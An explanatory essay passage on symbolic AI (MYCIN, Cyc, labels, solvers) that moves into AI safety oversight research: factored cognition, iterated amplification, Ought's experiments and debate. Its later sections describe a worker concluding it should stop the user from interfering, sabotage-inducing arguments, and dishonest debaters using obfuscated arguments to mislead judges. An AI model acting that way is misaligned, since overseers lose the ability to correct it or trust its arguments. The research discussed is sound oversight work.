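Defenders of *bounded rationality* accept this, because people miss things too. Beginners at chess, for example, overlook consequences they have enough information to work out. It is rational for a reasoner with limited time to stop early. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how the reasoner decides what to consider and what to ignore. He was right, but the bounded rationality defence still lowers the standard a program has to meet. Steven Pinker, whose account of the mind Fodor was attacking, lowers it further in *So How Does the Mind Work*.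 He objects that Fodor credits individual common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia. If Pinker is right, a model of one person need not explain how science finds unexpected connections, though it still has to explain how that person manages everyday tasks such as finding a spoon.

The third reply is to have the system learn what to select. ACT-R's utilities do this for a limited set of rules, and language models do it on a far larger scale. They routinely use relevant facts to answer questions that nobody prepared them for, which makes it hard to argue that no form of computation can handle relevance. But Fodor and Dreyfus were arguing against systems with explicit symbols and rules, and the success of learned selection supports much of their case, since nobody has written down the rules by which these models select.

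Tests of such models are easy to misread. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the frame problem to language models as a written prompt. Whoever writes a prompt has already selected a few of the countless facts about a situation, which is part of what the robot had to do for itself.

### Timing, errors and new tasks

As theories of how people think, these architectures have been best at predicting how long tasks take. Modellers assume that selecting and carrying out one internal action takes about 50 milliseconds, so a task with ten such steps should take about half a second, plus the time for seeing and moving. Using ACT-R's timings, Taatgen's model reproduced how people got faster at editing, rapidly at first and then more slowly. It also predicted that the more someone practises one editor, the less of the skill will transfer to another,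 which is consistent with earlier experiments on other tasks.

People's errors are harder for a model to match. Noise in ACT-R makes a model sometimes recall the wrong item or choose a worse rule, as people do. But the editing data gave the time per correct edit, so they cannot be used to tell whether the model makes the same mistakes as people. The model did better than people at first because Taatgen had assumed that it remembers its instructions perfectly.

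None of this shows that the architectures can handle tasks nobody has prepared them for. The three editors alone required 68 hand-written instructions. Taatgen, in *Cognitive Architectures* (2017), observes that an architecture starts with an empty memory and that modellers make up for this with ad hoc solutions, so even models within one architecture are often incompatible.

Taatgen also describes a model that comes closer to flexibility. It is based on an experiment in which people received a new three-word instruction on each trial, such as "same, sweet, left index". This meant they had to press with the left index finger if the next two words had the same answer to "is it sweet?". Each word in the instruction had four options, making 64 possible tasks. The model assembled each task from existing parts, but Taatgen had supplied those parts and a routine for turning three words into a task.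 The routine works only for this experiment, and he calls it a proxy for a more general process of constructing tasks.

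## Putting knowledge into a form the rules can use

Taatgen had to write his model's instructions by hand, and every other explicit system described so far needed similar help. Someone gave the resolution prover its clauses, the Bayesian network its arrows and GPS its table of differences. The post office proof worked because one premise was *Holiday(today)* and another contained *Holiday(x)*. If someone had typed "it's a bank holiday" instead of *Holiday(today)*, unification would have found nothing to match.

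Ordinary sentences also leave out distinctions that the rules depend on. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is identical, but Swedes all have the same king and do not all have the same mother. In logic the two sentences look different:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,(\text{Swede}(y) \to \text{King}(x,y))$$

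$$\forall y\,(\text{Swede}(y) \to \exists x\,\text{Mother}(x,y))$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the first formula, a single x is king of every Swede. In the second, every Swede has a mother, but different Swedes may have different mothers. People choose the right reading without noticing because they know about monarchies and mothers. Whoever writes the formula therefore needs knowledge that the sentence does not contain.

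### A rule from MYCIN

MYCIN was an *expert system*, a program meant to hold a specialist's knowledge of one field. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and, later, meningitis. It stored each fact as an attribute, an object and a value, followed by a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives the example `(IDENTITY ORGANISM-1 PSEUDOMONAS 0.8)`, which means that the first organism is probably Pseudomonas.

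MYCIN's rule 36 has three conditions and a conclusion:

- The organism is Gram-negative (the Gram stain is a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups).
- It has the shape of a rod.
- It grows without oxygen.
- Conclusion: it is Bacteroides, with a certainty factor of 0.6.

In the program, the first condition was written `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, where the variable CNTXT stands for the organism under discussion. Suppose the laboratory is certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the shape (0.8) and surer of the oxygen condition (0.9). MYCIN would take the lowest of the three, 0.8, and multiply it by the rule's own certainty, 0.6, to get 0.48. If another rule then supported Bacteroides with 0.4, MYCIN would add 0.4 of the remaining gap to 1, giving 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69.

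The program worked backwards, as the Logic Theorist usually did. To identify an organism, it retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried to establish the rule's conditions through further rules or by asking the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

The certainty factors look like probabilities, and their designers started from Bayes' rule, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the team's book on the project. They gave up a purely probabilistic reading, partly because specialists could not supply all the separate numbers it required. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter, explains a positive factor as roughly the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 20% to 68% removes 48 of the 80 points of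 doubt, so its factor is 0.6. In practice the numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated, and the team eventually thought of them as measures of importance more than of belief.

This arithmetic becomes unreliable when many weak rules apply at once. Ten rules with a factor of 0.4 each raise any hypothesis above 0.99, even if all ten rest on the same symptom. The rule writers had to look for such overlaps themselves because the program did not detect them during a consultation. The factors did not have to be precise, though. Experts needed only four or five levels of strength, and changing a 0.7 to a 0.8 rarely mattered.

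### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study published in 1979 that compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records and had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. Five faculty specialists at Stanford, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. Their prescriptions and MYCIN's made nine sets, and the tenth was the treatment the patients had actually received.

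Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it either equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (%) | Cases where most evaluators accepted the prescription (of 10) | Cases where the prescription missed a treatable cause |
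|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study is better evidence that it was as good as the specialists than that it was better. The ratings also show how much the experts disagreed. In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin alone, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

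The case of tuberculous meningitis best shows the value of rules. Five of the human prescriptions would not have treated it. One easily overlooked clue was that the patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. MYCIN checked the risk factors for every type of meningitis it had rules for, however rare. It also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a treatable cause, but they gave two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

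All this began from a summary written by someone who had already examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording. The team had planned to try MYCIN on the wards, where doctors would have done that work at a keyboard, but never did. A consultation required 50 or 60 typed answers, some of them already stored on other computers in the same building, and doctors preferred to phone a colleague.

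### The bottleneck

The early MYCIN had 200 rules, according to *Details of the Consultation System*, and the number later grew to about 500. Usually a specialist explained a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into a rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls this process, known as knowledge acquisition, "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems".

Getting rules from specialists took more than typing them in. Specialists tended to state a rule too generally and noticed the exceptions only when they saw it applied wrongly to a particular patient, so every rule needed test cases. They also divided up the subject using different concepts, and the team had no tool for reconciling them, so it appointed one person as "czar" of the knowledge base to keep it coherent. The team also tried to do without the programmer, with little success, because experts in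 more complicated fields had less time to spare.

The finished rules recorded less than the experts knew. A doctor might reason from A to B through two intermediate causes that nobody measures, but the rule would leave them out and record only "if A, then B". That was enough for choosing a drug, but when the researchers tried to teach with the same rules, students couldn't understand them. The format also didn't show what kind of connection a rule expressed. "All E. coli are Gram-negative" is a definition, "streptomycin can cause deafness" is a causal claim, and a third rule might record a coincidence at one hospital. The program could apply each rule as a primitive step but couldn't examine it any further.

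### When a case falls outside the rules

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984) called programs like MYCIN "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' original purpose and usually do not recognise their own limits.

His example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that from the diarrhoea, which needs separate treatment. The rules worked as written. MYCIN had facts about bacteria, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but its vocabulary did not include illness or death, so no rule could compare the two.

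Sometimes a gap in the program's knowledge is obvious. Doctors identified the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and anyone who typed in the name of a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". That is inconvenient but safe. The cholera advice is dangerous because it looks like good advice. It specifies a drug and a duration, and the doctor can inspect the chain of rules behind it and find every rule reasonable.

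McCarthy also entered a male patient with a culture taken from amniotic fluid, and MYCIN accepted it. The program had a rule that men are not pregnant, but nobody had written one connecting pregnancy with amniotic fluid, because doctors already know the connection.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American AI researcher, concluded that someone would have to write down the common sense that no doctor needs to be told. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode it in logic by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: people have to be awake to eat, they cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Even children's encyclopedias leave such things out. According to the paper's abstract, the project had by then taken 100 person-years of work and produced about a million handwritten axioms.

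To find missing knowledge, Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer had relied on readers to know something unstated. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof". So Cyc needs to contain the facts that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but not heads.

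The writer then looked for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads". The writer also had to add statements that ruled out a horse with two heads, or two horses sharing one head. Almost all of these statements were true only by default, and many held only in a certain context, such as a period of history or a work of fiction. A software tool flagged older entries that a new one seemed to contradict.

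Generalising saved Cyc's staff a great deal of work. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and so on for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, would take about 50 million entries. Instead, they entered the biologists' classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one group contains the other.

By 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of handwritten assertions, which had taken 2,000 person-years of work. Its notation was more expressive than first-order logic because it could also state facts about other statements, such as that one government hopes another believes something. This expressiveness made reasoning slower, so Cyc relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each quick at one kind of problem, such as following chains of places inside other places or solving quadratic equations. It used a general theorem prover as a last resort.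 Lenat admits in a footnote that the team switched the prover off after more than a million queries in a row reached it and ran out of time. Cyc was then no longer guaranteed to find every conclusion that follows from its assertions.

Some customers did use Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and get a list of candidates for a study, with the reasoning behind each choice. But Lenat had predicted that once Cyc contained enough common sense, it would learn by reading and running its own experiments. Yuxi Liu, in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), estimates that the project spent $200 million and accumulated some 30 million assertions, and concludes that it failed because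 Cyc never reached that stage.

Two years earlier, Lenat and Marcus had argued for Cyc on the grounds that an AI system must be able to trace every answer back to its sources if people are to trust it where errors are costly. They say Cyc can do this even for arguments a hundred steps long. They also list mistakes by the language models of the time. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote that Romeo commits suicide and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Language models have improved enormously since then, so that part of the argument is much weaker now. The argument about tracing answers still holds, but it does not answer Liu's objection, which is about learning. Lenat and Marcus also offer no measured comparison, and Cyc has no scores on public benchmarks that would settle how well it reasons.

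Adding entries did not always make Cyc less brittle, either. Each new fact fills a gap but can also combine with millions of others in ways its writer did not foresee. In an often-repeated episode from its early years, Cyc processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor. Its knowledge base included the fact that people contain no electrical parts. Cyc treated the razor as part of Fred while he was shaving, and generated a question about whether he was still a person.

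### What a label adds

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against the kind of language that describes such episodes by saying Cyc knew what a person was but was confused about razors. He argued that a programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program is supposed to demonstrate. He recommended calling it something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it understands. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused a good deal of needless excitement.

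Rule 36 still works if "Gram-negative" is replaced with K7, "rod" with K12 and "Bacteroides" with K90 throughout MYCIN. The program will run through the same steps and reach the same numbers, but a doctor who types WHY will get a rule about K7 and K12 and learn nothing from it.

John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), draws a stronger conclusion. He takes a small Bayesian network in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and so slippery. The mathematics does not use these labels, although they make the network seem clear. The same network could equally describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and through them sleep and the next day's work. For Wentworth, interpreting a system means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Labelling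 a node "tree" does not help with that, because someone still has to check that the node responds to trees, just as they would for a unit in a neural network. He even sees an advantage in neural networks, since nobody is fooled into thinking they already know what the parts mean.

One reader replied that the title goes too far because size matters. If one method solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to interpret, but a method with a trillion numbers is no easier to interpret than one with a quadrillion. Cyc, with its tens of millions of assertions, is closer to the second case than the sprinkler example is.

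Labels also guide the people who use a program, which Wentworth's argument leaves out. MYCIN's "rod" was connected to real bacteria through the doctor, who read the word on the screen, recalled what the laboratory had seen under the microscope and typed an answer. As long as people enter the facts and read the conclusions, their shared use of the words keeps the symbols tied to the world. Wentworth is right that the program cannot check this connection, so the rules process a false entry, such as a record of amniotic fluid from a male patient, like any other.

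### Letting a language model translate

The MYCIN team also tried to have a program do the translating. Matching keywords was good enough for a doctor's short replies, since each reply answered a question the program had just asked. Given a paragraph about a patient, the program extracted mostly correct facts but missed many. The team considered having it read medical journals, but decided that simplifying the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules directly.

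Language models have made this approach practical. A model reads a problem in ordinary language and writes formulas or a short program, and a *solver*, such as a theorem prover or the Python interpreter, executes them. If the solver cannot parse what the model wrote, it returns an error message and the model tries again. AlphaProof's training depended on such translations into Lean, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python in the same way for the protein problems of Filbry and colleagues. Those problems suited the method because they were set in invented worlds, so the model did not have to supply any outside facts.

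An error message appears only if something is wrong with the form. Suppose a model translates "Every Swede has a mother" on the pattern of the sentence about the king:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,(\text{Swede}(y) \to \text{Mother}(x,y))$$

The formula is syntactically correct, but it means that one woman is the mother of all Swedes. A resolution prover starts by giving her a name, say m. From the facts that Anna and Erik are Swedes, it derives *Mother(m, Anna)* and *Mother(m, Erik)*. If another premise is that people with the same mother are siblings, it concludes that Anna and Erik are siblings, and it can use the same steps to conclude this of any two Swedes.

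With the correct formula, the prover must name a mother for each person, *m(Anna)* and *m(Erik)*. Unification cannot make these two expressions identical, so the conclusion about siblings does not follow. The results differ only because the name m now depends on y, and the prover's steps are sound in both cases.

There are ways to catch such a mistake. Both MYCIN and Cyc could turn their notation back into stiff but readable English, and anyone who reads "there is someone who is the mother of every Swede" will see the problem. Cyc's contradiction tool would also have flagged the error if the knowledge base already listed two Swedes with different mothers. Lenat and Marcus suggest using the two kinds of system to check each other, so that a logical conclusion with hardly any parallel in human writing would be treated as suspect. Another option is to translate the sentence several times and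 use a prover to test whether the versions are equivalent. The prover would quickly find that the wrong formula implies the correct one but not the reverse. This doesn't help if all the translations contain the same mistake.

If a sound solver gives a false answer, at least one formula must be false, either because the original text was wrong or because the translation was. The method therefore moves errors from inference, where a machine can check every line, to translation, where someone has to compare a formula with what a sentence means. Counting correct answers misses some of these errors, since a wrong formula can still produce the right "yes" or "no".

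Omissions are harder to notice than mistakes. A faithful translation of the first four lines of the post office example does not prove that the office is closed at two o'clock, because it lacks the premise that an office that closes at noon stays closed. The solver will therefore report that the conclusion does not follow. A language model can easily add the missing premise, as people do, and the proof then succeeds. But the premise comes from the model's training, not from the text, and the solver will accept it even if this office reopens after lunch.

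## Dividing a question among people who each see only a small part

A solver works only on formulas, so it cannot detect a premise that the translator left out, whereas people can read the original sentences. If the smallest steps are plain English questions that people answer, nobody has to turn "it's a bank holiday" into *Holiday(today)*. Each step then takes some judgement, so it is no longer strictly mechanical. But a small enough question may need so little judgement that a trained network could answer it, or someone could write all the answers in a table.

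*Factored cognition* means solving a problem by combining small tasks from workers who each see little of the whole. *Factored Cognition*, an introduction by the non-profit research organisation Ought, starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. The person can look up facts and do calculations, but someone who has never studied physics could not answer a question about supersymmetry. In its thought experiment, the person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who have 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers appear at once. If each copy has 100 assistants too, the two layers contribute about 2,500 hours of work. A third layer brings the total to more than a century of full-time work, though no one has worked for longer than 15 minutes.

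Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, calls the unlimited version *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH". The name contains itself because HCH is defined recursively, as a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can do the same. Nobody could ever run it, but researchers use it to ask what a large enough group of such people could work out, and whether one person with a year to study would still know things that the group could not.

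The workers could run any computer program, since they could carry out its instructions one by one. Ought's researchers concluded that if the group fails at a problem, it is because nobody in it could come up with the right program. The difficulty is again choosing what to run, and workers can delegate part of that choice too, by asking "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then "What is the result of taking that approach?"

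A problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook is harder to divide. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and developed a feel for the subject, which a worker with 15 minutes lacks. The group would have to write all of that down explicitly. Ought's researchers did not know how to do this, and they noted the resemblance to older symbolic AI. They hoped to succeed where it had failed because they could accept decompositions that took an enormous amount of work, since they planned to train networks to imitate the results and never to run the full decomposition.

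### Meta-execution

Christiano's *meta-execution* specifies what each worker may do. It stores all information in messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers to other messages. A worker can therefore ask about a whole book by including a pointer to it, without reading the book. The process starts with a message that asks what should be done. The first worker sees only the top of this tree of messages and has four operations:

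1. View another part of the tree by following a pointer.
2. Create a new agent, meaning a fresh copy of the worker, and get a pointer to it.
3. Send an agent a message and see its reply. The message may include pointers that the sender has never followed.
4. Reply to whoever asked the question, which ends the worker's task.

Suppose the message is "Should [person] take [parcel] to [office], given [date] and [time]?", with pointers in square brackets. The worker might proceed like this:

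| Operation | What the worker sees |
|---|---|
| View [office] | "A post office with [address] and [opening hours]" |
| Create an agent | A pointer, [helper] |
| Ask [helper]: "Is [date] a public holiday?" | "Yes" |
| Ask [helper]: "Is a place with [opening hours] open at [time] on a public holiday?" | "No" |
| Reply "No" | Nothing more |

The worker never looked at the clock or the opening hours, and the helper never heard about the parcel.

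Messages and agents never change, so after the helper answers the first question, there are two helpers, the original and a new one who remembers the exchange. The worker can send the next question to either. This resembles Turing's person who forgets everything between steps and relies on a note. It also lets an inspector see exactly what information each answer could have depended on.

Each worker also has a budget of operations. The first worker might get a billion. Viewing something or sending a message uses one operation, and the sender must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget. The recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. A worker whose budget runs out has to reply immediately, even if only to explain that it needs more.

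At the end, an ordinary program has to turn the final message into an action, but it cannot interpret free text full of pointers. It therefore asks an agent for the first character of the output, then for the rest. It identifies each character by asking for its code number, and identifies that number by asking yes-or-no questions about whether it is zero and whether it is even. For example, the code for the letter N is 78. Halving 78 repeatedly and rounding down gives the answers even, odd, odd, odd, even, even, odd, which together determine the number.

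The cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano to show how this would work on a real task, and suggested finding the meaning of a 20-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. In Christiano's sketch, a worker considers all 19 places where the sentence could be cut in two. For each cut, the worker asks what each part might mean, how plausible each meaning is, and what they would mean together. Other workers divide the parts in the same way. Without reusing answers, they would ask more than a billion ($3^{19}$) questions about the meanings of phrases. The sentence has only 210 different stretches of consecutive words, so storing the answers would save nearly all of that work. But Wei Dai had picked the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous, and the sketch produced only one of its readings. Christiano was not sure that workers could find the other without searching a large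 database of text.

### Replacing the worker with a table

William Saunders, who later joined Ought, pointed out that people were using one name for two different proposals. In one, the worker, usually called the *overseer* in this literature, has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as possible. In the other, the worker sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set and passes on everything else unread.

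Christiano favoured small inputs for security. Some text, such as a clever but misleading argument, might persuade a helpful worker to sabotage the project. A vote among ten copies of the worker would not help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. The persuaded workers could also pass the argument on to others. If the set of possible inputs is small, people can search it for such attacks in advance.

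Christiano guessed that $10^8$ inputs would probably be safe and $10^{30}$ probably would not, and was unsure about sizes in between. He based the lower figure on how many inputs people could test. A person trying one input every 30 seconds would get through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could try two million. He expected a deliberate search to find dangerous inputs at least 10 times as often as random testing, and perhaps 1,000 times as often. The ten people's year of work would then be equivalent to at least 20 million random tests, and perhaps two billion.

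Saunders worked out roughly how much a worker could see at each size:

| Type of input | $10^8$ inputs | $10^{30}$ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Image with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |

The last row is probably too generous, because it assumes only about six likely choices for each word. Even so, a worker at the safe size could not read this sentence in one go.

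If the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the worker's response to every input and replace the worker with the resulting lookup table. The table would be like the one that controls a Turing machine, but with a hundred million rows instead of four. Filling it in at 30 seconds a row would take about 400 working years, which is long but not impossible. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that workers with small inputs could do it.

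If such a table were enough for general reasoning, it would be a complete list of primitive steps in readable English. Christiano called this a "core" for reasoning. He thought that if his approach worked well, there was about a 50% chance it would use a core people understand and a 50% chance it would use a messy one learned from people. Nobody has yet identified which questions the table would need to contain.

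### Knowledge that needs the whole sentence

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai (2018) argued that workers given only small inputs would be unable to use much of what they know. For example, a fluent translator can translate a sentence but cannot state all the rules behind the translation. The translator can use this unstated knowledge only when seeing the whole sentence in context. If several workers see two words each, none of them can use it.

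Wei Dai thought the same applies to understanding a request and to being helpful while keeping the user in control. Workers who saw only fragments would take language too literally and often miss ambiguities.

Christiano accepted the point about translation and proposed to "go on breaking tasks down anyway". After enough division, the group might know no French and be able to decide only to consult a dictionary. He thought this could be acceptable if the group could still learn from outside sources, including human translators. Wei Dai replied that this brings back the original dilemma. If the group learns from experts in large pieces, an attack may corrupt what it learns, and if it learns in small pieces, it loses the experts' knowledge again. He also asked what the group would add over simply training a network on translations.

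Christiano thought that a group of workers who each see only a small part of an image could classify it, although recognising a picture seems to depend on seeing the whole even more than translation does. He described a game in which two debaters see an image and try to convince a judge, who cannot see it, of what it shows. One says that the image shows a cat because the animal has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first says that two lines separate the left ear from the background and meet at an angle of about 60 degrees. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano had played three rounds and believed that an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that the workers could classify images by following the same tree of claims from the pixels upwards.

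Three rounds are not much evidence, and the game makes the task easier because the debaters see the whole picture and use what they see to choose the ear, the line and the pixel. The judge only checks the last claim. The game therefore suggests that a judgement about an image can be verified in small steps, but workers who had to reach that judgement from the pixels would first have to find the right lines among an enormous number of possible ones.

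A division can also go wrong even when every worker does a reasonable job. Christiano gives the example of splitting the question of what to do into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly mistaken, the second worker may correctly conclude that the best way to achieve those values is to stop the user from interfering. Christiano suggested asking instead what to do given a best guess about the user's values, so that the worker keeps in mind that the guess may be wrong and that the user may have more to say.

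### Training a network on the answers

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested a way to get the benefit of a huge group without needing one. In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a question into subquestions, copies of a neural network answer them, and the person combines the answers. The network then trains to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful for harder questions. At first the network answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. A second network learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers, so the person has to do this less often.

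The experiments used five toy tasks, and a hand-written program took the person's place. In one task, a rule σ sends each of up to 64 items to a new position, and the network has to work out where item x ends up after k moves. The program divided this question using the equations

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

The question of where x is after 13 moves can be divided into where x is after six moves, where six more moves lead from there, and where one last move leads. Questions about single moves are primitive and always get a correct answer. Dividing the whole question into single moves would still take 13 of them, but a network that has already learned to answer questions about six moves can answer each six-move question in one step.

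The networks learned all five tasks almost as fast as networks trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. The result supports the idea that learning how to divide a question can take far fewer examples than learning to answer it. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it is not evidence that people can divide realistic questions, because a programmer had already worked out how to divide the ones in these tasks.

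The finished network also does not keep the decomposition that was explicit during training. It learns to give the answer in one go and may reach it by a completely different method.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tested dividing questions among people. It first had participants break down tasks and produce answers, then switched in 2019 to having them evaluate experts' work. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment based on 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert.

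An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Even if the claim was false, the expert then built an argument for it from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Participants, who had not read the review, each saw a single step. They estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotes, or how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

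From the claim alone, participants could only guess. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51. The arguments helped:

| What participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
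| The claim with subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers waited until they had seen the data to choose, for each row, how to combine different people's estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. In the last row, a step failed roughly when its most sceptical judge put it below 23%. Other settings brought the share of correct verdicts down to 59% or 55%. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the extra level of subclaims helped, and some participants in the last row saw more text.

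Participants disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Requiring every step to pass reduces the harm from this credulity, but it also makes sound arguments more likely to be rejected. If each step of a sound four-step argument has a 90% chance of passing, the whole argument has only a 66% chance.

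Some mistakes happened because participants did not see the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults, which was clear only from remarks scattered through the review. In another case, the evidence for a true claim was the cumulative effect of a long paragraph, and no short quote conveyed it. Wei Dai's objection predicts such mistakes. Ought expected larger arguments to help, but the experiment used at most two levels, so it could not test this.

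### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Ought's experts could point to weak steps because they had read the review. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed a more general version of this arrangement, called *debate*. Two AI systems argue for different answers and narrow their disagreement until a human judge can settle it, as in the game about the cat.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by which a judge can check a long computation by reading very little of it. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step. If there is an error, the other debater, Bob, gives its location. The judge reads the location and checks that one step, which consists of two inputs and an output. For a computation of about a million steps, the location takes 20 binary digits and the check takes three more, so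 the judge reads 23 digits in all. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the error.

Real debaters sometimes cannot. Experiments with human debaters led Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, to describe *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is wrong, but neither knows where the flaw is. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to defend the claim that it has no prime factors picks a number X and argues:

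1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one statement must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to tell which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges in the same way. With a million ranges, at most two contain a factor, so a judge who checks one at random has at most a 2 in a million chance of finding a false statement.

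The honest debater's own argument consists of the quick test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain an error too, though they cannot say where. The judge now has two long arguments. For each, one debater says an error is very unlikely, the other says there must be one, and every step the judge checks is fine.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, where finding the flaw seemed to require looking at every part of the argument. The honest arguments were also long. One had around 30 parts when the debaters had worked out less than half of it, and where it ended, the largest disagreement was between about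 100% and 96%.

A dishonest debater can construct such arguments without knowing what the flaw is. They choose a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, they either are defending something true or have assumed enough false claims to support almost any answer.

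Barnes and Christiano expect the same problem in iterated amplification, where a person has to rely on answers they cannot fully check. They also observe that experts can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert's concepts may rest on experience, and replacing them with simple steps can make the argument so long that even the expert could not find a mistake in it.

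### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

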